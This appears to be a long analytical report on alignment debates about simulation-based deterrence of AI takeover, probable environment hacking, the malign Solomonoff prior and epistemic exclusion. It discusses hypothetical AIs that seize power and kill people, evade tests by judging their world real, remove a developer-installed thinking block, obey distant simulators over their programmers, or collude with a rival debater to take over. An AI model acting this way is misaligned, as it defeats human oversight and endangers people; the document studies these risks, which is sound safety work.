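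Because of its rule about timing, this is the clearest example of a scheme aimed at middling reasoners. A very simple AI never considers the simulators. A somewhat cleverer one might consider them and still refuse to give up a real planet for a favour from beings it has never seen, although Matolcsi doubts that such a mind could manage a takeover. A causal reasoner clever enough to establish that its world is real would also keep the planet. The scheme works on an AI between these, which can guess what simulators would want but can't yet tell whether they exist. Thinking harder before deciding doesn't solve the AI's problem, because a simulated AI that tries to find out whether it is in a simulation loses its ten planets.

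An AI that followed updateless decision theory (UDT) wouldn't need the rule. It would spare the Earth even after learning that it was in base reality, just as it would hand God the $5 after the coin had landed heads. The rule is meant to get the same result from a causal reasoner that doesn't yet know whether it is in base reality. So if the deal is good, becoming more capable doesn't make an AI immune, and the AI has no reason to want immunity.

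### How confident the AI has to be

Suppose an AI wants as many planets as possible, perhaps to turn them into paperclips, which is the standard example in this debate. Let *p* be its credence that it is in one of these simulations. Sparing the Earth gains it ten planets if it is, and costs it one planet if it isn't. It should comply when

*p* × 10 > (1 − *p*) × 1

which means when *p* is greater than 1/11, or about 9 percent. Matolcsi would pay less for worse behaviour. For an AI that killed many people in its takeover but permanently left some of them alive and free, he would pay two planets, and the threshold rises to 1/3.

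The AI might lose more than a planet by sparing humanity, because turning the whole Earth into a factory may be the quickest way to start colonizing space, and every year of delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for rival aliens who might get there first, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million. He thinks enough people care about their families to devote one part in 10 million to this purpose. That is again ten times the AI's loss, so the threshold is still 1/11.

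The AI's credence that it is in a simulation depends on how often civilizations succeed and how many simulations each successful one runs. If half of them succeed and each of those runs two simulations, every two civilizations produce one real takeover and two simulated ones. On the indifference principle, an AI that has just taken over should then be two-thirds confident that it is in a simulation.

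More generally, if a fraction *s* of civilizations succeed and each runs *N* simulations, the AI should comply when

*s* × *N* × 10 > (1 − *s*) × 1

The right side is the number of planets that real AIs give up, and the left side is the number that simulated AIs receive. If one civilization in 100 succeeds, each successful civilization has to run ten simulations and give away 100 planets. If one in a million succeeds, it has to run 100,000 simulations and give away a million planets, which is still very little for a civilization that owns galaxies.

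These calculations assume the simulators will reward the AI as promised. Wei Dai, who has come to doubt his own UDT, objected that nothing people do today can bind their descendants. He compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult might honour such a vow if it covered only one part in 100 million of the fortune. Wei Dai answered that this fraction would matter more to future utilitarians than it does to us, because they would have a good use for every planet.

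Another commenter thought that a young AI might give even odds that the simulators would keep the promise. The expected reward would then be five planets and the threshold would be 1/6, so the scheme can still work if the AI has considerable doubt about the promise. But Matolcsi weakened his promise, accepting advice not to commit unconditionally to acausal trade before anyone understands its dangers.

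### Whether copies should count

Nate Soares had criticized ideas of this kind in 2022, and Matolcsi wrote partly in reply. In one plan Soares criticized, the AI gives humans half of the universe, and they use some of it to simulate and reward AIs that do so. If the humans give back 1 percent of the universe, an AI that cooperates ends up with 51 percent, when it could have kept 100 percent. Matolcsi agreed that this plan fails. In his own scheme, the rewards come from civilizations that solved the problem without the AI's help, and they give more than they ask for.

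Soares first criticized the new proposal because he thought it asked the AI to hand over control of its universe. He withdrew the criticism after another commenter pointed out that it asked for only one planet. He agreed that such an offer is worth something to the AI, provided that the winners give enough to make up for how rarely they win.

Soares still objected to the simulations themselves. He argued that an AI that wants paperclips in the outside world cares how many paperclips there will be under each policy, not how many copies of itself are in simulations. If its goal is instead to have good experiences, averaged over all its copies, then creating copies and treating them badly unless they obey is a threat, which he thought a sane reasoner would ignore.

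The inequality above supports the first half of this. Only the product of *N* and the reward matters, so one simulation that gives the AI a million planets is as attractive as 100,000 simulations that give it ten each. The AI could be certain that it was in base reality and still spare the Earth, if it reasoned about policies and trusted the winners to reward simulated AIs that follow the same policy.

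Matolcsi accepted this for an ideal reasoner, but he thought the other commenters were far too confident that the first AI to take over would reason ideally. It might well follow causal decision theory (CDT), as he thinks many humans do, and would then respond to the chance that it is in a simulation. Running many simulations would take few resources compared with the payments, so he would run them in case they help. Another commenter doubted that humans are such good causal reasoners, since people often resist threats when giving in would leave them better off. This commenter also warned that older superintelligences might retaliate against anyone who fools young ones.

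Matolcsi's answer keeps the scheme viable by using a different argument for each of two kinds of AI. It also means the simulations matter only for an AI that the three-band claim would put in the middle band.

### Finding the right AI to pay

Soares also argued that the survivors wouldn't know which AIs to reward. Perhaps one AI in a hundred wants paperclips and another wants giant gold obelisks, and survivors can't easily work out what goals the AIs that destroyed other civilizations had. A commenter supposed that describing an AI's goals takes 100 bits, which would make 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) possibilities, too many for anyone to simulate.

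Matolcsi replied that no single civilization has to. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world constantly divides into branches, so the winners in each branch could pick one kind of AI at random. A goal that occurs in one losing branch in 2<sup>100</sup> would then be rewarded in about one winning branch in 2<sup>100</sup>, which is the right proportion.

He also gave an example that doesn't need many worlds. Suppose there are only two AIs, one in base reality and one in a simulation. One wants paperclips and the other wants corkscrews. Both know that the simulated AI will get ten planets if it gives up one, and that the real AI will get nothing for giving one up. Neither can tell which it is, so each should give up a planet. The simulated AI doesn't have to resemble the real one, as long as neither can use its own goals or history to work out where it is.

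Soares replied that this last condition is very hard to meet. He compared the problem to gas that was compressed into the corner of a chamber and has since spread out. It is easy to invent a plausible arrangement of the particles, but almost impossible to invent one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Simulators could likewise invent plausible young AIs, but hardly any would match an AI that real history produces. If there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> plausible inventions for each real possibility, an AI with a good enough understanding of physics should be almost certain that it is real.

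Matolcsi answered that the AI is no better at recognizing real histories than the simulators are. It learns that gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared and that its makers have two eyes, but it has no way to know that such details are more common in base reality. Each detail is equally surprising whether the AI is in base reality or a simulation, so the AI that began with a credence of two-thirds should keep it.

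Soares and his opponent were negotiating a $100 bet, to be settled by a panel of judges, when Soares conceded that the simulators needn't be so much worse than physics at producing realistic AIs. The simulators could find a planet where life had evolved by itself, wait until its inhabitants were about to launch an unaligned AI, and use that one. If the simulation was convincing enough, the AI should accept the trade.

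Soares's concession was narrow. He still thought that a superintelligence would be hard to fool with an invented world, and that the number of copies doesn't matter. He also said the likely result was that aliens would buy our saved minds, which he wouldn't call survival. Matolcsi still wanted to run some invented worlds, because an AI might eventually notice that there were no friendly aliens within reach.

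They also disagreed about how rare success is. Soares pointed out that someone can give humanity a 20 percent chance without believing that it succeeds in 20 percent of branches. The outcome may already be almost settled without our knowing what it is. If success requires 75 independent 50/50 quantum events to all turn out in our favor, it happens in about one branch in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The survivors could then hardly buy back a single star, even if they offered everything they had.

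Matolcsi thought this figure much too pessimistic. He argued that a few changes in the weather affect which children are born and which governments fall, and that such things surely change the odds by more than that. He and another commenter also asked why Soares worked on AI safety if he thought it made so little difference. Soares clarified that he had meant the figure mainly for people who can already hear the AI's factories approaching. He was unsure about a doomed Earth with years still to go, but guessed that saving it would take more than 75 such events.

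The commenter suggested that a civilization doesn't have to rely on branches that split off recently, because all civilizations facing this danger could in effect insure one another. If each civilization that succeeds spends a thousandth of its resources on rescuing the others, a success rate well under 1 percent might be enough. Soares compared this to asking for cancer insurance after a lifetime of smoking, when the tumour is already visible. Civilizations that can see they are careful have no reason to join a pool with those that aren't. The commenter replied that civilizations should agree before they find out which kind they are, as people do when they buy insurance young. Soares came to accept that such a scheme might contribute something, but he expected kindness to contribute more.

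### Simulations run by the AI

An AI that has taken over can run simulations too. One commenter argued that it could create many more simulated young AIs than humans do, and let them take the Earth without penalty. Its younger self would foresee this and conclude that it was probably in one of those simulations and would not be punished for taking the Earth. If AIs win far more often than humanity does, they would have far more resources for running these simulations.

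These counter-simulations don't help an AI that values planets in proportion to their number. Let *b* be its credence that it is in base reality and *h* its credence that humans are simulating it. If the humans would give it ten planets for sparing one, it spares humanity when *h* × 10 > *b*. Adding simulations in which its choice makes no difference lowers *h* and *b* in the same proportion, so its decision stays the same. To change that decision, the older AI would have to reward its younger self for taking the Earth. But any planets it gave to a copy that wants paperclips would have become paperclips anyway, so the copy gains nothing by earning them. If the older AI rewards AIs with different goals, it loses the planets it gives them. Matolcsi thought it would be unwilling to offer more than people who would give ten planets to save one.

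Counter-simulations are more of a problem if the AI cares only about its own survival. An AI that rules the universe can easily promise to keep every copy of itself alive. Matolcsi had hoped for a better bargain with such an AI, in which it would hand the universe over to a successor that shares human values and agrees to keep it alive. He said he didn't know whether the AI would instead prefer to win and then rescue its own copies. He thought it would still leave humans alive on Earth, because doing so would take almost none of its resources and would improve its chances of survival if humans are running the simulation.

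### Threats, offers and what would have happened otherwise

Whether a sophisticated AI should refuse to go along with such simulations depends partly on whether they are threats or offers. In the earlier exchange about Nelson's plan, one LessWrong user replied that deterrence must fail if every AI makes itself ignore threats and any such simulation counts as a threat, then asked whether anyone had a concrete definition of a threat.

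A definition of a threat needs a baseline. Suppose a man tells a drowning swimmer that he will throw her a rope for $100. If he is a passerby, he is making an offer, because she would drown without him. If he is the lifeguard, he is threatening not to do his job. The baseline differs between the two cases, even though his words and her choices are the same.

The simulators' message to the AI is similarly ambiguous. If the AI kills its simulated humans, the simulators soon stop it. This leaves the AI worse off than if they had let it keep control, so the scheme looks like a threat. But the AI has lost nothing compared with never having existed, and it may even have gained a server to run on.

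Soares's test determines the baseline from the simulators' reasons. They are threatening the AI if they would have left it alone had they known it would refuse, and the AI would have preferred that. Refusal works in Mechanical Blackmail for the same reason. By this test, the simulators are clearly not threatening a paperclip-making AI, because it loses no paperclips in the outer universe if it refuses and gains ten planets' worth if it complies. A policy of refusing would only deprive it of the reward.

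The test is less conclusive for an AI that wants to survive. Matolcsi would guarantee survival to an AI that hands over power, give a 50 percent chance to one that only spares the humans, and at most 25 percent to one that harms them unnecessarily. Suppose there are nine simulated AIs for each real one, and a real AI that keeps power is certain to survive.

| What the AI does | Expected survivors out of ten | Average chance of survival |
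|---|---|---|
| Harms the humans | at most 3.25 | at most 32.5% |
| Spares the humans | 5.5 | 55% |
| Hands over power, if its successor always protects it | 10 | 100% |

Without the simulations there would be one AI, and it would survive. An AI that wants as many survivors as possible therefore prefers that the simulations exist, even if it refuses, and should regard the scheme as an offer. But if the AI cares about the average chance of survival, refusing lowers that chance from 100 percent without the simulations to at most 32.5 percent with them. It would prefer that the simulators had never started, so for this AI the scheme is a threat.

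Matolcsi tried to make his plan an offer rather than a threat. He rules out torture, wants every AI to end up glad it was created, and would give it much more than it gives up by doing what he asks. His reasons are mainly moral, but he also wants an AI that refuses threats to have no reason to refuse him. If an AI's goals were cruel, he would look for a substitute that it valued as much. For example, an AI that loved fox hunting might get thirty planets stocked with robot foxes instead of ten with real ones.

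These restrictions leave a gap for an AI that is miserable and hates having been created, but still doesn't want to be shut down. Simulators who follow Matolcsi's rules would never create such an AI, and if it knows this, it can infer that it is in base reality and that killing everyone carries no penalty. Matolcsi accepted this gap, partly because he thought such an AI unlikely and partly because it might treat the creation of miserable copies as a threat and refuse to give in.

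### Whether simulators would care about humans

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mainly respond to a different plan, which they say they have heard from senior people at AI companies. Under this plan, developers would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until the AI could never be sure it had reached the real world.

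They argue that the AI could tell a simulation from reality, because reality contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run and includes an explanation of how the AI came to exist. If the AI made a superhumanly clever trade on the stock market, people might make a billion trades within the next day, and its developers couldn't fake those. This objection is strong against simulations run by an AI company but much weaker against Matolcsi's simulators, who might have a whole planet of real traders.

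Yudkowsky and Soares treat more powerful simulators, ones outside the AI's universe, as a separate case. They say a superintelligence might wonder about such beings but would have no particular reason to think the beings care what it does to humans, and they might just as well want it to kill them. It would have to weigh these remote possibilities against the resources on its home planet, which are especially useful when it is starting to expand.

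This is the "many gods" objection to the basilisk again, but with smaller stakes. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance of being in base reality, and that friendly simulators would give it ten planets for sparing the humans while hostile ones would give it ten for killing them. The AI spares them if its credence in friendly simulators exceeds its credence in hostile ones by more than 5 percentage points, so the friendly simulators need more than 55 percent of the remaining probability. A modest reason to think one kind of simulator more likely would be enough to decide the AI's choice, though a vague suspicion that someone might care would not.

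Matolcsi had tried to give such a reason. Whoever simulates Earth just before an AI takeover probably has some connection with Earth, and a civilization descended from humans has an obvious motive to reward an AI for sparing humanity. He hoped that the AI would read his post and take it as evidence that people like him would reward it if they won. He conceded that an AI might think of so many other motives for simulating Earth that it ignored them all. His reason has some force, but how much depends on how strongly the AI believes that civilizations like ours sometimes win.

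Even an AI that accepts it may do terrible things first. Matolcsi thinks the risk of losing part of a ten-planet reward wouldn't stop such an AI from using nuclear weapons on a large country if that made its takeover more likely to succeed.

### Claims that greater intelligence makes compliance likelier

*Alignment by default*, a LessWrong post, argues that even a slight suspicion of being in a simulation would be enough to make an AI spare humanity. Yudkowsky estimates that leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight in a shell of solar collectors would reduce a superintelligence's income by a fraction of 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. The post argues that the AI's chance of being in a test of its mercy is surely greater than that. The AI would also refuse to lower its estimate of this chance when it found evidence that its world was real, because a real AI would find such evidence too, and the simulators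 want to know what it would do then.

A commenter replied that other tiny probabilities also count. Surviving humans might fight back or build a rival AI, and sparing them might slow the AI's expansion. These risks shrink if the AI can quickly take complete control of the solar system. Someone answered that a more powerful AI might be more likely to spare us, so trying to confine it could be a mistake. The commenter thought this possible but the wrong lesson to draw, and warned against relying on such reasoning. If the suggestion is right, power makes an AI more likely to spare us by making it less risky to do so, not by improving its reasoning about simulations. Another commenter listed simulations that test for something else, such as the best design for the shell, and the post's author ended up almost completely unsure what would happen.

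*The Simulation Gambit* makes the bolder claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI will see cooperation as its dominant strategy, the best one in any circumstances. In the paper's scenario, several superintelligences decide whether to cooperate with humans or defect, and any of them may be a "honeypot", a fake ally that the simulators use as a test.

| | Other AI cooperates | Other AI defects | Other AI is a honeypot |
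|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | −5 | 10 |
| Defect | 15 | 0 | −∞ |

Defecting is better by 5 whenever the other AI is real, so cooperation isn't dominant. The argument depends entirely on the infinite penalty. If an AI that defects in a honeypot loses 100 instead, it should cooperate only when it thinks the chance of a honeypot is above 1 in 23. An infinite penalty would also justify defecting if there were any chance that simulators punish cooperation. A cleverer AI would be more likely to notice this.

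*The Simulation Gambit* predicts that by 2027 leading models will flag more than 15 percent of their own high-stakes outputs as possibly misaligned when nobody is supervising them. It also predicts that more capable agents will defect less often. The paper says it would be wrong if models became more deceptive and harder to shut down as they improved, without also becoming more open about their faults. It also notes that an AI might search for a long time, find no sign of a simulation, and then stop cooperating.

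Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, takes the evidence to show the opposite, that deception increases as models become more sophisticated. He doesn't expect an AI to reach the right beliefs without help, so he proposes instilling a worldview called Simulation Theology, in which our universe is a simulation for training humans. In this worldview, an AI that harms humans spoils the experiment, and whoever runs it may then shut everything down, including the AI. Habdank draws an analogy with research reporting that psychopathic people behave better if they believe that a god sees everything they do. He presents the worldview as a hypothesis to test and doesn't claim that it is true.

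The AI would have to believe this threat of termination without evidence that anyone had made it. Publishing helps Matolcsi's plan, because an AI that reads it learns that some humans would like to reward it for sparing humanity. But the AI would learn from Habdank's paper that its religion was designed to control it.

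## Distant superintelligences and what an AI believes about its surroundings

Matolcsi's simulators would exploit an AI's doubts about its surroundings to protect humanity, but someone else could exploit the same doubts against us. A superintelligence in a distant galaxy or another universe might simulate so many AIs like ours that ours concludes it is probably one of them. The term for this, from Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, is "probable environment hacking". (Arbital was a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote about AI alignment.)

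### An attack on beliefs

Suppose developers build an AI to do what its programmers want. It can't observe their wishes directly, so it infers who or what most likely caused the keystrokes it receives and serves them. Now suppose a distant superintelligence simulates 999,999 AIs that receive the same keystrokes, and neither they nor the real AI can tell which of them is real. If the real AI works this out and follows the indifference principle, it becomes 99.9999 percent sure that the superintelligence is behind its keystrokes. It still wants to serve its programmers, but it now believes its programmer is the superintelligence rather than the developers who built it.

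The superintelligence never touches our AI. The harm comes from our AI's own model of what a superintelligence would do. Arbital lists three conditions under which the attack should work:

1. The AI reasons about what causes its inputs, and treats itself as part of the world it is reasoning about.
2. It expects distant superintelligences to care what happens in our region, and to follow theories in the same family as FDT and UDT. Such a superintelligence may run the simulations because it expects our AI to predict that it will.
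3. The AI's goals refer to something in its surroundings, such as its programmers, so a change in its beliefs can change whom it serves.

The third condition would not apply to an off switch that works no matter who the AI believes pressed it, because the people in the room can still press it.

Unlike blackmail, this attack involves no demand. The victim in Mechanical Blackmail can refuse because she knows what is being asked of her. The AI with the altered beliefs thinks it is helping its programmers, which it already wants to do, so it sees no downside to complying and no demand to refuse.

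UDT offers a partial defence. An AI that already knows what it wants for the outside world can act as if it were outside any simulation, since that is where its choices matter most. An AI that is still learning its goals by watching people is more vulnerable, because the superintelligence could fill its simulations with creatures that look and act human at first, then reveal different wishes. The AI could try to ignore every hypothesis in which it is simulated, but someone would have to specify which hypotheses those are, which seems difficult.

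Like the basilisk, the superintelligence would rather bluff than run the simulations our AI believes in. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had written about the problem before, suggested in the comments on Arbital that an AI with such beliefs has failed to learn, since it should notice the pattern after wrongly predicting a hundred times that it is in a simulation. The reply was that its belief might be true. Simulating a young AI takes very little of a superintelligence's computing power, so if ours is too good at forecasting to fall for a bluff, the superintelligence will run the simulations. Better forecasting then makes the attack use slightly more computing power but doesn't prevent it.

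### Agents inside the simplest explanation

Christiano's own version concerns the Solomonoff prior, an idealized rule for making predictions that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Under this rule, every hypothesis is a computer program that prints a sequence of data. A program *L* bits long gets a weight proportional to 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so each extra bit halves its weight. To predict what follows 0101, you discard every program that doesn't begin by printing 0101, then compare the total weights of those that print 0 next and those that print 1. The rule favours short programs, however long they take to run.

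*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains how this could go wrong when you are predicting what someone will type. One program simulates the person and her surroundings. Another simulates our whole universe from the beginning and picks out her typing. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours, and prints what they report. The third program might be the shortest, even though it sounds very roundabout.

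Xu compares it to an invented programming language in which you have to type every character ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to put ordinary Python code in quotation marks and repeat characters only in the command that runs it.

The inhabitants of the other universe may have goals of their own. If they work out that people in our universe use the Solomonoff prior to make important decisions, they can report everything accurately until a decision they care about, and then report whatever will lead us to choose what they want. The program that produces them only has to describe a universe where such beings evolve. It doesn't need extra instructions to deceive us, because the beings think of the deception themselves.

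Xu estimates that such a program might need about 16 bytes to specify the Game of Life (a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule), a suitable starting pattern and a way of reading the output. He allows between 10 and 1,000 bytes for a universe that produces intelligent life. The data behind an important decision would probably take up at least a million bytes, so specifying the universe adds very little. An honest program may also start from a simple universe, so whether the roundabout program is shorter depends on how many more bits each needs to find the right data.

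Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, thinks the attackers would have a large advantage here. An honest program needs a "bridge rule", a long and arbitrary-looking rule that states which patterns of matter correspond to the pixels in the AI's camera. The attackers can write their output somewhere easier to describe, such as their equivalent of the spins of electrons. Kosoy supposes in the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that this shortens the description by 100 bits. That would multiply the odds that the AI is in a simulation by 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. If something else made the simulation a trillion times less likely, the AI would still favour it by about 10<sup>18</sup> to 1.

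Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly, so no real AI will use it. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), Matolcsi argues that the danger doesn't depend on it. He imagines a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. People ask it whether to give in to an alien civilization's territorial demands. If the Oracle thinks it is probably in a simulation, it will honestly predict whatever the simulators are likely to show it, and they may have their own preferences about who gets the territory.

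### How quickly experience would correct the AI

Attackers who influence a prediction also risk being found out. If they predict something that doesn't happen in our universe, the AI learns that their hypothesis was wrong. Another reviewer of Xu's post therefore thought the argument must be missing something. Given enough data, the Solomonoff prior predicts as well as the best program in any world a computer could generate, so programs that keep distorting their predictions will lose their influence.

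But nobody knows how much data is enough, and a few distorted predictions may be all the attackers need. Suppose they start with Kosoy's 100-bit advantage and give 99.9 percent odds to something that doesn't happen, while the honest program was nearly certain it wouldn't. Their advantage falls by a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits, so they can make roughly ten such errors before the honest program catches up. The guarantee also doesn't cover worlds that respond to the predictor's output, as the reviewer pointed out, so it doesn't cover an AI that acts on its predictions.

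Kosoy argues that one error may be enough if it leads to something irreversible. In the attackers' simulation, something wonderful happens if the AI replaces itself with a program they have designed, and something horrible happens if it doesn't. Our AI can't tell whether it is in that simulation, so it replaces itself. The wonderful thing never happens, which shows that the AI wasn't in the simulation, but by then the attackers' program is in charge.

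Threats are better suited to this than promises. An AI that obeys soon discovers that a promised reward hasn't come, but it never finds out what would have happened if it had disobeyed.

This example brings the threat back, and commenters on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) disagreed about whether refusal helps against it. One made the usual case for refusal, arguing that attackers won't bother to simulate an AI that ignores them, so such an AI should give almost no credence to being in their simulation. Another replied that an AI needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and that manipulated beliefs seem no different to the AI from its other beliefs. Even the conclusion that its beliefs are being used against it would be a belief, and so could be manipulated too.

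If the AI recognizes that its prediction of disaster comes from someone who wants to influence it, it can refuse, as in Mechanical Blackmail. But it might simply expect every action except one to end terribly, without recognizing where that expectation came from. It might then not ask whether the disaster depends on its own policy, just as a person who believes a stove is hot doesn't ask whether the stove would have been cold if they had a policy of touching stoves.

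### Whether the attackers would get that far

Several objections concern the attackers rather than the AI. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* objects that the attackers would have far less computing power than the system they attack. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so the beings inside its programs can't use it or simulate anyone who does, and it's unclear how they could find out which decisions depend on it. One reply to the post was that many problems have both fast and slow solutions, so the attackers need only predict more efficiently than the system they attack. It is harder to establish that they could predict that system's important decisions with so much less computing power.

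Attackers with different goals might also cancel each other out, as rival basilisks might. Xu replies that weights fall so steeply with program length that the simplest universe may have most of the influence. Even if a hundred universes had equal influence, each could try to exert it with 1 percent probability and otherwise not interfere. Each would get a hundredth of the resources on average, which may be plenty if the resources are vast.

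Wyeth had long dismissed the malign-prior argument because he thought that if the best available rule of prediction gives serious weight to simulators, we should too. He changed his mind partly because he realized that the Solomonoff prior gives no special weight to the possibility that a computer is running it. An agent using the prior would therefore be surprised to find itself inside a robot, and might adopt strange hypotheses to explain this.

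Wyeth still lists many conditions that the attack requires. The attackers' universe has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve in it fairly early, because pointing to a very late time may take too many bits. The inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing other universes and have enough computing power to do it. They may also have to coordinate with other attackers. Our universe has to be computable and preferably simple, and our AI has to be able to reason about theirs. Even then, he doesn't think their hypothesis would start far ahead of the alternatives.

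The simulation hypothesis should also become less probable to the AI over time. If the attackers intervene only at moments that are both important and easy to describe, such moments must eventually become rare, and the AI will learn that nobody intervenes. Wei Dai had suggested that the attackers could avoid this by ending each simulation soon after intervening, then restarting it from a state that matches our untouched world, so that the simulations always outnumber reality. Wyeth concedes that an AI might fear intervention for many years, especially around important decisions, but guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. That seems reasonable given how many steps in the argument are uncertain, but it depends on how many bits each side needs, which nobody has counted.

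### A different picture of the self

Xu thought the problem might come from the strange way the Solomonoff prior measures simplicity. In a review of his post, Kosoy argued that the problem threatens any sufficiently powerful AI with a design she calls Cartesian, in which the AI's hypotheses are directly about its own observations and actions.

She illustrates this with a being that seven wizards summon to save their world. The being wants to help whoever summoned it. It masters the world's physics, but physics doesn't explain why it is the summoned being instead of a milkmaid. It then develops "metacosmology", the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life wants. It learns that many civilizations would simulate a world like this one, and would focus on the summoned being because they want to influence it. Since this explains why it is the summoned being, it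 concludes that the simulators summoned it, and serves them instead of the wizards.

According to Kosoy, an AI is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, has a Cartesian design and can reason well enough to do metacosmology. Any powerful AI needs to prefer simple explanations. The ability to do metacosmology comes with greater intelligence, so a Cartesian AI becomes more vulnerable as it improves, and further improvement doesn't obviously make it safe.

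A commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95 percent confident of anything so abstract, and was sure that no argument of this kind would lead to stabbing a family member. Kosoy answered that metacosmology might explain the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain. The commenter then asked why an equally clever AI would believe the attackers if Kosoy herself wouldn't after thinking it through. Kosoy replied that the argument depends on who hears it. The attackers have no reason to simulate a milkmaid, so a milkmaid who knows everything the summoned being knows should remain unconvinced. Two equally intelligent reasoners can therefore disagree about whether their shared world is real, and the attackers fool the more powerful one.

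She proposes building AIs that don't give their own point of view this special status. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, defines agents whose hypotheses describe both the physical world and the computations it runs. ("Infra-Bayesian" reasoning lets an agent plan for the worst case when it can't assign exact probabilities.) An agent can work out from such a hypothesis where its own program is running, so it doesn't need an arbitrary bridge rule. Kosoy conjectures, but hasn't proved, that two such agents in the same universe would reach the same conclusions about it. If so, an AI would be no easier to convince than we are.

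She thinks a Cartesian AI might also learn to reason this way by itself. That could protect it from outside attackers, but the part of it that learned this reasoning might be an agent with its own goals.

The remedy could also weaken other safety measures, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge so that each can win only if the other loses. Physicalist agents care about which programs run and what those programs output, and in the current theory no two of them can have exactly opposite goals. Two such debaters might do best by taking over the world together and then running both their programs on input indicating that each has won.

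### Forbidding the thought

Yudkowsky's simpler advice on Arbital is that developers should probably try to stop an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences at all, unless it is meant to act in the world with full autonomy. This approach, called epistemic exclusion, deliberately keeps the AI in the weak band of the three-band claim. The AI could be superhuman at engineering but as safe from acausal threats as someone who had never imagined them.

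Christiano considered this futile, because a sophisticated AI will be able to think of anything that humans have already thought of. Kosoy makes a similar objection to relying on an AI's inability to do metacosmology, since it may acquire the ability as it grows. Her critic on LessWrong suggested that an AI could be made to dislike rethinking its whole picture of the world on such grounds, and to stop and ask a human whenever its motives conflicted. Kosoy replied that an AI that stops for every small conflict will never do anything. If its developers let it tolerate some conflict, the attackers' hypothesis may easily exceed that margin, because a Cartesian AI finds the hypothesis astronomically more likely.

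*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes how the exclusion might cause its own failure. Developers build an AI for one limited task, which in Yudkowsky's example is to put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate. They give it benevolent goals and block it from thinking about distant superintelligences. Then it reads Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, in which hackers hunt a mysterious figure who answers so slowly that his messages might come from beyond Earth. The AI realizes that it can't assume it knows who its makers are either. When it tries to think about who else they might be, it runs into the block.

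Well-meaning humans probably installed the block, but an alien superintelligence would install the same one after taking control of the AI. Because the AI wants to serve the real humans, it feels obliged to remove the block and check. It then has to face distant superintelligences with untested defences. The post recommends designing those defences as carefully as the rest of the AI, though its author admits having no idea how.

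Telling the AI about the block in advance might make it less suspicious, but a simulator could tell it the same thing. A more serious weakness is that the post offers only one story, in which the AI is both curious enough to investigate the block and able to remove it. The story shows that good intentions won't keep a capable AI from breaking the rule, and may even be its reason for doing so, but it doesn't establish that exclusion is harder than robustness.

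The main critic in the comments doubted that the AI needs protecting. Even if a superintelligence has made a trillion copies of the AI, the critic asked, how would the AI know that it exists or what it wants? Like critics of the basilisk, the critic also objected that rival superintelligences could make other demands. The post's author suggested that the AI could pick up on hints, as people do with someone who isn't being straightforward, though judging by stories about bargaining with demons, it shouldn't.

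The critic replied that no hint can reach the original AI on Earth, since nothing connects it to the superintelligence, and that the copies can't receive hints either, since they have to be identical to the original. An AI that did receive a hint would therefore know that it was in a simulation, and it would then face the ordinary problem of dealing with people who control its surroundings.

This rules out hints, but Kosoy's summoned being didn't need any, because it inferred what simulators want from a general study of civilizations. No one knows how much such a study could reveal, and the answer determines whether an AI that breaks the exclusion finds one dominant attacker or many with conflicting demands. The critic also conceded that if copies of an AI do outnumber the original, the AI would be rational to take this into account, and no special safeguard prevents it from doing so.

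### Norms instead of threats

Andrew Critch argues that civilizations with no causal contact would do better to work out which norms a great many civilizations could agree on. He sees little reason for them to bargain in pairs, let alone to simulate each other simulating each other. He calls this search for shared norms "acausal normalcy", and thinks moral philosophers have been doing something like it for centuries. He also thinks it is wrong to picture the most capable minds dealing with each other as attackers and victims, as this report has so far.

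Critch expects norms that are mostly about respecting boundaries. One is that you should put only true and helpful beliefs into a mind that is open to your influence. Another is that a civilization should get some form of consent before it fills another's surroundings with copies of itself. Environment hacking would violate the first norm and perhaps the second. If Critch is right, a young AI could be safe partly because most superintelligences disapprove of such attacks, even if it did not know how to refuse them.

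He doesn't claim to have proved that these norms would prevail, and he strongly suspects they aren't compelling enough for AIs to discover and obey them automatically. A commenter objected that the more powerful a being is, the less it gains from cooperating. A superintelligence has little to fear from a young AI on Earth. It might fear other superintelligences, but it may not know how it ranks among them, and the norms could end up favouring the strongest.

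Bostrom's draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) goes further than Critch and considers whether we should defer to such norms. His "cosmic host" is whatever set of beings has preferences that dominate on the largest scale, such as simulators, superintelligences, galactic civilizations or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists because it could exist in several independent ways. For example, we might be in a simulation, or the universe might be infinite. He argues that if the host's members have norms, we have moral and self-interested reasons to respect those norms, much as a guest has reasons to follow the rules of a house.

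Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than we are at working out what these norms require and understanding why to follow them. It may therefore be more able and more willing to let distant minds influence it. This is nearly the opposite of the three-band claim. The two views are compatible only if a superintelligence can distinguish norms from threats, following rules it would want everyone to follow while giving nothing to those who threaten it.

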